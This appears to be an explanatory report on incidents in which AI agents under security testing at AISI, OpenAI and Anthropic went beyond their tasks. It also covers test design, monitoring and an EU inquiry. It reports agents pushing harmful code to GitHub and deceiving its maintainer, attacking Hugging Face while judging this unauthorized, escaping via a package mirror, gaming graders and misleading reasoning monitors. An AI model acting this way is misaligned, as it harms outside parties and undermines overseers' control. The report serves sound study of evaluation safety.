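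In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project on GitHub and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The actions began on July 25. AISI noticed them on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and ended all the runs within an hour.

AISI now requires a reason for allowing internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding live monitoring, checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and finer network controls for its cyber ranges.

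### Faulty tests or misbehaving models?

In its July report, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Good evidence suggests that faulty tests contributed to the incidents at all three organizations. Anthropic's agents had false information about their connection, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

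In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

Faulty tests don't explain every case. Some of AISI's agents went beyond the test even when their instructions were sufficient to solve the task properly. At OpenAI, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized but continued, while others refused to take part.

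The best evidence that the models themselves were partly responsible comes from Anthropic's second investigation. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited what the model had seen. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, which the researchers also built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Since the exercise was the same, the difference must come from the models. The rates outside a simulation are less clear for all three, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

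Anthropic has therefore revised its first explanation and now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness. It also concedes that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Even the internal model that stopped probably did so by chance, since it usually continued the attack when the researchers restarted its run.

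The two explanations are compatible. Suppose the shop accidentally connects its test to the real payment system. If the agent refunds the kettle, it has done what the shop asked, and only the shop has made a mistake. If the test order is missing and the agent finds an employee's password and refunds a stranger's order, the shop is still responsible for the connection, but the agent has also gone beyond its task. Anthropic's incidents resemble this second case. Either a closed connection or a more careful model would probably have prevented them. The models bear more of the responsibility in OpenAI's incident because they created the opening themselves.

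### A test of staying on target

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model attacks things it isn't authorized to attack. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in the equipment around the target. Getting this flag is difficult, but easier than solving the task. A well-behaved agent should leave it alone, even if its attempts at the task itself keep failing.

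OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Sol's rate at 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned task only 1.3% of the time, so it nearly always failed the task but stayed within the authorized target.

That is a large improvement, but a rate of 0% doesn't mean that Astra never exceeds its authority. The test covers two planted services and one kind of task, and it can't rule out rare events. An agent that stayed on target in all of 300 runs could still have a true rate of straying of about 1%. Anthropic's first three incidents were much rarer, involving only 6 of 141,006 runs.

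AISI got a less reassuring result from the same model, Astra, in a different test, which used simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the prompt didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked prohibited targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the prompt more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500, so clear instructions evidently help a great deal but don't eliminate the problem.

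Astra's suspicion that it was being tested makes both results harder to interpret. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, which it was, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. In separate tests by Apollo Research, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its runs at maximum effort. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehavior it measured to be weak evidence of whether the model is prone to misbehave.

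### Which scores still count?

If an agent gets its answer from outside the test, its score for that task is invalid. Most of the OpenAI agents that went on to attack Hugging Face already had the correct flag, which they had worked out from the benchmark's public code. They continued because the public version of the grader also checks how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so it would have passed them anyway. Testers should discard such passes and repeat the runs after closing the gap that allowed them.

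Other runs may also be invalid, because OpenAI's agents shared discoveries across runs and the usual margins of error assume that runs are independent. If one agent finds an answer and passes it to four others, the five successes amount to only one independent success.

Impossible tasks distort scores and encourage cheating. If none of the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks can be solved, the highest score an agent can get without cheating is 700 out of 898, or 78%. Removing such tasks before the test would also give agents one less reason to cheat.

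Stronger agents also need to be tested on more restricted networks. OpenAI's package service was a local mirror, which the previous section recommends for repeatable tests, and it became the route out of the sandbox. A mirror is therefore part of the boundary and needs the same protection as the sandbox. For an agent with strong hacking skills, it is safer to have no mirror and no network access. However, real attackers have internet access, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could help them do.

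These tests also need monitoring as they run, because reading transcripts afterwards can correct a score but happens too late to protect anyone outside the sandbox. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and came to light in August. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, however. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. Its live blocking monitors caught such behavior reliably. A monitor should therefore also check actions and network traffic, and the people who receive its alerts need clear authority to stop the test. If they stop a run, the tester should report it and explain how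 it affected the score, as with crashes.

Most tests of tool use, including the shop's, need much less than this and can leave the model's normal safeguards on.

### The European Commission's inquiry

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may also have legal consequences. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, asking about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU.

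As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unnamed sources had told Bloomberg that proceedings could begin in December or January. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

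The main legal uncertainty is whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. The sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October because the agents were being tested, not used by customers.
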